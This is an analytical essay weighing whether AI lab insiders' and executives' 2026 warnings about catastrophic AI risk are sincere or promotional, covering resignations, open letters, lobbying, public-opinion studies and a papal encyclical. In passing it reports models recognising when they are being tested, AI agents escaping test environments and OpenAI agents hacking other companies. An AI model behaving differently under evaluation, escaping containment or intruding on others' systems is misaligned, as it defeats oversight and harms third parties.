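Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but did not describe any particular decision.

Sharma left to study poetry, according to a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by To Vima, that does not name him. He was unlikely to profit from a warning about AI that way, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But he had been at Anthropic long enough to have earned some shares, so he probably gave up less than Kokotajlo had been willing to lose. Sharma may have known a good deal about how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, but he did not share it in his letter.

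### More than 1,100 signatures

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, drew far more people. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

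The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Most of the staff who signed risked little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, so their employees were not defying them by signing. Still, 267 people on the July list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing could hurt them.

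In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement by the first evening. The estimate relies on LinkedIn headcounts, which include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was probably higher. People who had not signed may have disagreed with the statement or may not have heard about it yet.

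thezvi praises the cautious wording because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risk. For the same reason, a signature reveals little about what the person believes. In their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Nate Soares, who did not work at a lab, complained that the opening, which says a better future "is not guaranteed", was a mild way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2% or 90%.

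Some comments are better evidence than the signatures because they describe what the writers had seen in their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic researcher, said he had written code by hand a year earlier but no longer did. Neither could know from experience what would happen if the acceleration continued, and Joseph said he was not sure where it would end.

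### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the July statement and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023 and where he worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it was known for its work on safety.

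He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post by paddo (2026), records his suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

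Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay six months before they owned any shares. paddo repeats a report that he joined only in July, which would make his stay even shorter. Either way, he left with no Anthropic shares, weeks before the company was expected to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the first shares and then posted the same warning.

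He still owns shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own offering. If frightening people makes AI companies more valuable, he could profit. But if governments adopted the ban he suggested, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value, so the shares give him a reason to keep quiet as well as a reason to exaggerate.

It is harder to establish what Jacob Coxon knew. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". In a Time interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. He considered AI safe for people to use today, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher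 Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).

Coxon accused the company of irresponsibility without having seen it compromise safety. He apparently thought that taking part in the race was irresponsible, however carefully a company behaved. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives a similar account, in which he regarded the safety work as genuine but too weak to withstand the pressure on it.

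Coxon told Axios that models often recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). If so, their public warnings understate their fears, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were promotion.

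Several journalists wanted more evidence from Coxon. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples, and quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. They were right that he gave regulators nothing to investigate, but even an email showing that a manager skipped a safety test could not show that a future system will escape control.

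### Evan Hubinger's reply

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

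Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this for a public relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of the share offering. The admission about the plan is hard to explain as marketing. A company might like customers to think its next product will be immensely powerful, but it has little reason to tell investors that nobody there knows how to control it. Hubinger is also unusually well placed to know whether a plan exists, because he is one of the people who would have to write it. He might hope the admission would bring more money and staff to alignment research, but that motive would not make it false.

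Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web points out. Axios explains that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger's job gives him better evidence than most people have about how today's models behave and how well safeguards work, but he has no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

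Two of his colleagues also backed Coxon. Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. This pattern would fit the credibility reading, because senior staff see more. But many of Anthropic's early employees came from circles already worried about AI, and early employees have had the most time to reach senior posts. An anonymous survey asking staff when they joined and what they believed beforehand could help separate the two explanations.

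### Facts and forecasts

| Who warned | What others could check | What was opinion or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI's exit terms and Microsoft's test in India, both later confirmed | A 70% chance of catastrophe |
| "Right to warn" signatories, 2024 | Contracts and gaps in the law that discouraged staff from speaking | That AI might cause human extinction |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Nothing specific | That the world is in peril |
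| *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, July 2026 | In some comments, how much of the labs' work AI now does | That progress may outrun human control |
| Coxon, September 2026 | What colleagues believe, which three of them confirmed, and how often models recognise tests | That AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | That Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | A chance of extinction above 10% within a decade |

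The checkable statements are about contracts, company conduct, the speed of research and the beliefs of staff. They are relevant to some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, since a company that skips a safety review, or has no plan for controlling its most powerful systems, is more likely to make a serious mistake. But someone who accepts every item in the middle column could still think extinction very unlikely, for instance because they agree with Yann LeCun that machines will not seek power.

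How much staff give up to issue a warning also has little to do with how much the warning reveals. Hubinger kept his job and told the public something important about Anthropic's work. Coxon gave up his job and his prospective shares, but he said he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe, Gizmodo reports.

### Rewards for leaving

People who resign in alarm can also gain from it. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted, and three AI policy accounts shared his posts within 15 minutes, according to paddo. By the next day he had a Wikipedia article. He told Wired that he might become an independent commentator or work for an organisation that audits AI companies, and Gizmodo observes that he now has more choices than the week before.

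Others have done well after leaving. Kokotajlo later led a group whose scenario *AI 2027* became one of the most widely read forecasts in the field. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.

These rewards make speaking out less of a sacrifice, but only to the extent that the person expected them. Coxon arranged some publicity, as most people with a message would. He had little reason to expect fame, because Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier had drawn a small fraction of the attention he received.

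### Shared books and overlapping names

Coxon first read about rogue AI as a schoolboy, in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026). He also admires *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was publishing forecasts about AI before he joined OpenAI. Neither man's fear of AI began at work, which supports the view that alarm spreads through reading and friendship.

Coxon's history is also partial evidence against that view. After reading Bostrom's argument in the book that a superintelligent machine would turn on people, he spent three years making models more capable. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who was never among the loudest critics. He changed course after watching the systems improve, much as Hinton and Bengio did. His resignation is therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether Bostrom's argument is correct.

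Adding up resignations, letters and supportive replies would overstate how many people have given warnings, because some would be counted two or three times. Coxon, Hubinger and Leike had all signed the July statement, as had at least one of the thirteen signatories from 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

### The people who say nothing

A single resignation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because news reports cover researchers who quit out of fear but seldom mention those who leave for a better salary or those who stay and are not worried.

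Anthropic had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026. Suppose each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm in a given year if the company's work were harmless, and a 1 in 100 chance if it were dangerous. The chance of at least one such resignation would be more than 99% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so the fact that somebody resigned in alarm is, by itself, almost no evidence either way. The number of resignations would be far more informative, because the company should expect five or six a year if its work were harmless and about 56 if it were dangerous.

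Nobody has published a count of staff who resigned over safety fears. The Wall Street Journal called Coxon's departure one of the first examples of an Anthropic employee leaving for that reason, so the public total is evidently small. This is only weakly reassuring, because worried people may stay because they want their shares or think they can do more good inside. Hubinger stayed while putting the risk of extinction above 10%. Joseph, who leads the kind of work Coxon did and presumably knew at least as much about it, was worried enough to sign the July statement but had not resigned at the time.

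### A hundred million views

Coxon's warning reached far more people than any earlier resignation had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours, so the final total may be higher. paddo also gives about 1 million for Sharma, without specifying a period, but may be repeating Lichtenberg's number, since paddo's post cites Fortune's coverage of Coxon.

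The view count for Coxon's post also depends on the date. Forlini reported over 150 million views within two days, and the count was 169 million after five. His post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's had at about the same age. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that it had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

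The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for the way an alarm can grow as people repeat it. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can call it to mind. When someone voices a fear, those who hear it can imagine the danger more easily. They repeat the fear, which makes it seem more plausible to the next group. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can start from a true warning as easily as from a false one.

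The view counts are not evidence of danger, because nearly everyone who saw Coxon's post had no way to check it, and it would have spread about equally well whether or not he was right. Leike, Sharma and Coxon also gave broadly similar warnings but drew very different numbers of views. Sharma's warning in February 2026 got far fewer than Leike's in May 2024, and Coxon's in September got over a hundred times as many as Sharma's.

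paddo prefers another explanation, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already believed once others have spoken. That kind of cascade can carry information. If many lab employees had separately concluded that their work was dangerous and kept quiet, their coming forward would show outsiders something new. It may describe the replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton. It can't describe the millions of strangers who shared the post, because they had no inside knowledge to reveal.

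Coxon thought his post had spread because it came shortly after AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were more willing to believe the worst of the industry. The escapes are evidence about what AI agents can do, but that evidence was public before Coxon resigned, and the spread of his post did not strengthen it.

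## AI company leaders who warn about their own products

Jacob Coxon gave up a job and prospective shares to warn about AI, but chief executives who give similar warnings keep theirs, and they speak for companies that need to raise enormous sums. If insiders' warnings are really promotion, the evidence should be clearest in what these executives say and do.

Critics make three different charges:

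- Advertising: a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so warnings help to sell it.
- Regulatory capture: warnings lead to rules that are supposed to restrain large AI companies but in practice serve them, for example by keeping out smaller competitors.
- Distraction: talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

An executive's warnings could have all three effects even if the executive believed every word.

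### Danger as advertising

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A machine that could wipe out civilisation, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings help sell the technology whether or not anyone intends them to, so he does not accuse anyone of lying.

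Others are more suspicious of these warnings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch calls Anthropic's warnings "doom marketing" and says they support its brand as the ethical AI company. Katch's example is the April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model Anthropic presented as dangerously powerful.

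Critics of a technology can also advertise it by accident. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw credits Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, with the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and so spreads a seller's exaggerated claims. For example, people who complain that Meta's advertisements can control minds are repeating something Meta would like advertisers and investors to believe. Vice has applied the idea to talk of AI killing everyone. The critics Vinsel describes usually gain nothing from sales of the technology, but an AI executive who warns of extinction is also selling it.

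Serazio's own research counts against a simple form of the charge that these warnings are advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials promote convenience, showing AI organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. If talk of danger helps AI companies commercially, it is more likely to attract investors than customers.

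Warnings meant as promotion should cluster around fundraising and product launches, but timing is a poor test because AI companies are nearly always launching something. If a company has eight evenly spaced launches or funding rounds a year, and a warning counts as suspicious when it comes within three weeks before or after one, then a warning would be suspicious in 48 weeks of the year. Dario Amodei's warnings became more urgent in autumn 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But AI agents had recently escaped from tests, which would also have prompted a sincere person to speak.

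### The inverted moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix combine the three charges into one theory. They begin with the word "AI", which people use for chatbots, for small programs that help detect breast cancer, and for superintelligent machines that nobody has built. Because one word covers them all, people easily attribute the imagined powers of future machines to the products companies sell today.

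Some argue that the AI panic reverses the pattern Stanley Cohen described, in which moral entrepreneurs condemn a marginal group. In their view, the main people raising the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of frontier labs, and the supposed villain is an imaginary, humanlike version of their own software.

Critics argue that these warnings make the product seem powerful and inevitable, which raises its market value. They say the warnings also help companies argue for more capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules, so that they can build the technology before China does.

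Luccioni and LaCroix argue that fear also makes political disputes look like engineering problems. People who object to data centres or to the use of artists' work without permission are arguing about who bears the burdens of AI and who decides how to use it. If the main question is instead whether a future machine will escape control, the companies' engineers become the authorities. Luccioni and LaCroix take this idea from the sociologist Stuart Hall and his colleagues, who argued that during a crisis, elites direct public frustration at visible symbols instead of its causes. On this account, even protesters can help the companies when they describe AI as a single unstoppable force.

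The theory is most convincing about responsibility. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, much of the discussion was about "rogue" AI. Luccioni and LaCroix object that this framing made a company's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the technology, when familiar rules on cybersecurity and product safety could deal with them. Their objection is fair even if everyone at OpenAI sincerely fears AI.

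They are less convincing about who drives the alarm. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned about AI long before frontier labs existed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were not selling AI when they developed the modern arguments. The University College London survey found that university researchers named existential risk about as often as industry researchers did.

The theory is also hard to test, because Luccioni and LaCroix treat alarm and optimism as two ways of winning support for the same companies. An executive who promises to cure all disease therefore fits the theory as well as one who predicts extinction.

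### What Altman and Amodei said earlier

Sam Altman warned about superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, which is evidence against the idea that executives warn in order to sell their products. In June that year he also said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

He had no product, but he still had something to gain. OpenAI began as a non-profit that needed donors and researchers, and Elon Musk, its most prominent early backer, already feared AI. A frightening account of the future would have helped recruit people like Musk.

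The change in Altman's statements is more informative. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. He was playing down the danger just as OpenAI had far more to sell. Fear may have helped him start the company and then become inconvenient, as a cynic could argue, but that would imply that alarm is bad for an established AI business.

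Amodei's record is similar in some ways. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which covers accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to work faster. He and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence. The paper shows that he cared about AI safety before he had a company, but not that he already expected a catastrophe.

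In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how good a world with powerful AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". He would have had little reason to counter that reputation if it was his best advertisement. Unlike Altman, though, he gave some of his starkest warnings when his company was at its most valuable.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

Some people claim that a Big Tech conspiracy is behind the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested this claim by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about the risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and most had profited from the AI boom. If the fear served these companies' interests, their leaders should have been spreading it.

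Most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of these companies who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of very few senior executives at these companies to sign the 2023 statement on extinction.

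Private remarks suggest the same. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that the people there who talked about extinction usually meant it, though an anonymous colleague may not be neutral.

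Lovely's evidence is strong against the idea that the whole industry spreads fear on purpose, but weaker against the narrower claim that fear helps young AI companies. Microsoft and Amazon already had huge businesses to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic were asking investors to pay for machines that did not yet exist. The executives' denials are also not good evidence that AI is safe, since Nvidia, like the comics publishers, would lose a great deal from restrictions.

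### Lobbying for and against particular laws

The regulatory capture charge is plausible because large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. Luccioni and LaCroix mention licences, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures as rules that could protect established labs, depending on their design.

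In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. If he wanted rules that would hold back his competitors, one would expect OpenAI to have supported such rules when legislators wrote them.

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few small companies could spend that much, so the bill would mainly have restrained the largest ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be "disastrous".

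This looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying than a plan to keep competitors out of the market. It may still be a form of regulatory capture, because a company can serve itself by weakening rules as well as by promoting them. A company that calls for regulation in general terms earns goodwill and risks nothing until somebody drafts a law.

Anthropic asked the California legislature to narrow Senate Bill 1047. After legislators made many of the changes, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The next year it endorsed a milder California law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a proposal in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years.

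Anthropic's support for Senate Bill 53 is what we would expect from a company that fears its own technology, but Anthropic already published safety plans, so the law required less change from it than from a company that did not. Edison's proposed voltage limits also favoured his own system, but far more drastically. The heaviest duties in Senate Bill 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep start-ups out.

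By September 2026 the companies had less control over the politics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published after Coxon's resignation, described the labs as "in full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused them of racing to build a "death machine". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks frightening and said that guardrails were necessary. Companies hoping to write gentle rules for themselves would not have wanted this reaction. They may have had such a plan and seen it go wrong, but the reaction shows that raising alarm is a risky way to carry one out.

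### Whether extinction stories distract people

Many researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, resent the attention that extinction gets. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects complaints from both sides. Critics say that extinction dominates discussion among regulators and funders, and that the attention to it helps companies that are doing harm now to recruit students. People who worry about extinction dispute that they get more than their share of the money. Some of them compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

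*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much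 it would matter.

The extinction headlines did frighten people a little. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. But they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Last experiment |
|---|---|---|
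| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would, on average, pass the usual 5% test by chance. The one result that suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

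These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A committee that can hold only ten hearings a year has to choose between topics such as extinction and biased hiring software, even though a reader can worry about both.

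Government actions in 2026 suggest that any such effect is limited. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand were among the places that temporarily halted data-centre construction, as residents objected to the strain on land, water and power. Public resistance to AI's present harms grew in the same year the extinction warnings were loudest. It might have grown faster without them, but nobody has shown that.

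Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. They wrote before Coxon's post, however, which prompted members of Congress to call for new rules.

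### Newport's dilemma

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to these warnings on moral grounds, whether or not they work as marketing. He asks readers to imagine Ford warning in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same, which he calls "doom trolling", when it published a report in June 2026 on AI systems that improve themselves.

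Newport considers the companies' behavior indefensible whether or not they believe that their products might destroy humanity. If they do believe it, he argues, they should immediately stop making the products and use all their resources to stop everyone else. Otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The companies usually answer that if one of them stopped developing AI, the others would continue. This argument is stronger for AI than for a product like a truck. If Ford stopped selling a truck that caught fire, its customers would be safer whatever other carmakers did. But if any company's AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's employees and customers would still be exposed to OpenAI's systems even if Anthropic closed.

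Whether the answer is good enough depends on what the company changes by staying. Suppose its competitors would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it closed. By staying, it adds 2 percentage points of risk, through its own systems and by making the race faster, but removes 3 points through safety research that others copy. The total falls to 9%, and staying is justified. If the research removes only 1 point, the total rises to 11%, and Newport is right that the company should stop. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people estimating them would lose their businesses if they concluded that staying raises the risk.

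A company that blames its competitors should at least be working on an agreement that would let everyone stop. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dismisses Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for coordinating a slowdown as a "throwaway response to a looming apocalypse", and the proposal certainly falls far short of the all-out effort Newport demands.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written the day after Coxon resigned, Newport describes the dangerous systems as agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing them with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He guesses that the companies continue because many of their leaders and staff believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

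If that is right, the companies are sincere, and ideology is leading them to create part of the danger they describe. Newport remains scathing about them, but this explanation is closer to the social reading of the alarm than to the promotion reading. He may underestimate the commercial motive, since customers will pay for agents that can work alone for long periods, even if they do not want agents that hack.

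### Disclosures and a six-week delay

Companies can also show what they believe by admitting failures or accepting delays. If their warnings are promotion, we would expect them to keep quiet about defects. Incidents in which AI agents have broken out of test environments suggest that the agents are capable, but also that the company running the tests was careless.

These disclosures are therefore hard to classify. Marx thinks such stories impress investors, but they also alarmed Congress. When an agent had broken into another company's systems, the disclosure was not entirely voluntary, because the victim might have made the incident public anyway. A disclosure is better evidence of honesty when outsiders could not have found out about the incident and when the company describes its own mistakes as plainly as the agent's abilities.

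OpenAI has also published reassuring findings. According to Newport, it scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. A company trying to make AI seem as frightening as possible would be unlikely to publish that. The findings do fit a subtler sales message, that today's product is safe to buy and tomorrow's will be powerful enough to threaten the world, though that message could also be true.

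In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay is stronger evidence of concern than an essay, because it can put a company behind its competitors. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and its competitors had not agreed to stop.

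The delay, then, does very little for safety. It is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity the more the company lost by it. Releasing a model six weeks late could lose the company customers to a competitor, even if it hardly slows AI progress worldwide. But the announcement also supported Anthropic's reputation for caution, and a company that cared only about its image might accept a six-week delay for that benefit. A year's delay would be much harder to explain that way.

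### What the warnings have earned

If the warnings are meant to make people trust AI companies, they have not worked. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of American adults were confident in November 2026 that technology leaders would act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group in the Pew Research Center's survey. Euronews (2026) cites another Pew finding, that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

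Leaders who warn about AI do not seem to be more popular than those who don't. In August 2026 a CNBC poll asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, and that 69% did not trust Altman. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 24% trusted Amodei. Some respondents may barely have heard of Amodei, so the gap between him and Nadella does not reliably show how warnings affect a leader's reputation.

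People can also distrust AI company leaders for different reasons. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans that November about the leaders of major AI companies "in general". Someone who rates them as untrustworthy may think they exaggerate the danger to make money, or may think the danger is real and they are reckless to create it. Most people in Britain also have a negative opinion of AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular.

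Investors may react differently from the public, because they can dislike Amodei and still conclude that a technology he fears will be very valuable. This is why the charge that such warnings serve as advertising still holds in Serazio's version, which does not assume that executives planned the effect or lied. An executive's sincere warnings can frighten voters and impress investors, and profiting from them does not show that his fear is mistaken.

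Of the three charges, the evidence counts most strongly against distraction, at least as a claim about ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi tested for the effect directly in thousands of people and did not find it consistently. The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the companies' lobbying, but OpenAI opposed strict rules when it had the chance to support them, which counts against the idea that the companies spread alarm to get such rules.

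## Clergy, parents and politicians join the alarm

By the autumn of 2026, the groups that led earlier technology panics were warning about AI too. A pope had devoted an encyclical to it, bereaved parents had sued chatbot companies, and a senator had proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences for some violations. The AI alarm no longer comes mainly from the technology's makers. How much it still differs from earlier panics depends on whether these groups took their fears from the makers or had their own.

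### *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative papal teaching documents. He had signed this one on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on what employers and governments owed workers during the Industrial Revolution.

Pope Leo was mostly worried about what people would do with AI. As Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia report in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (2026), he blamed a "culture of power" for the race to develop it. He thought a few private companies held too much power and data, which was especially dangerous for children and other vulnerable people. He wrote that AI was helping make war seem normal, and that it was "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions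 to machines. He also said higher profits could not justify systematically sacrificing jobs.

Some of Leo's concerns overlap with those about catastrophic AI risk. An AI system that can already decide whom to kill would be more dangerous if people lost control of it. Leo also asked developers and politicians to slow down, as many AI researchers do. But solving the control problem would not answer his main complaint, because a few owners would still have enormous power even if every AI system did exactly what they wanted. "A more moral AI is not enough", he wrote, if only a few people decide what its morality is.

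Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the presentation. Fortune (2026) called him a curious choice because he is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist. In the remarks Anthropic (2026) published, he talked about job losses, parents' worries about their children's minds, and the "mysterious, even unsettling" things his team finds in models. He did not mention extinction. He said that every frontier lab, including his own, faces pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

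Olah was inviting people outside his industry to judge it on moral grounds. Anthropic risked little by this, since the pope cannot regulate it, and some critics thought the Vatican had given its approval to a company that was preparing to sell shares. Still, Olah conceded a point that sceptics often make, that insiders' interests influence their judgement even when they mean well.

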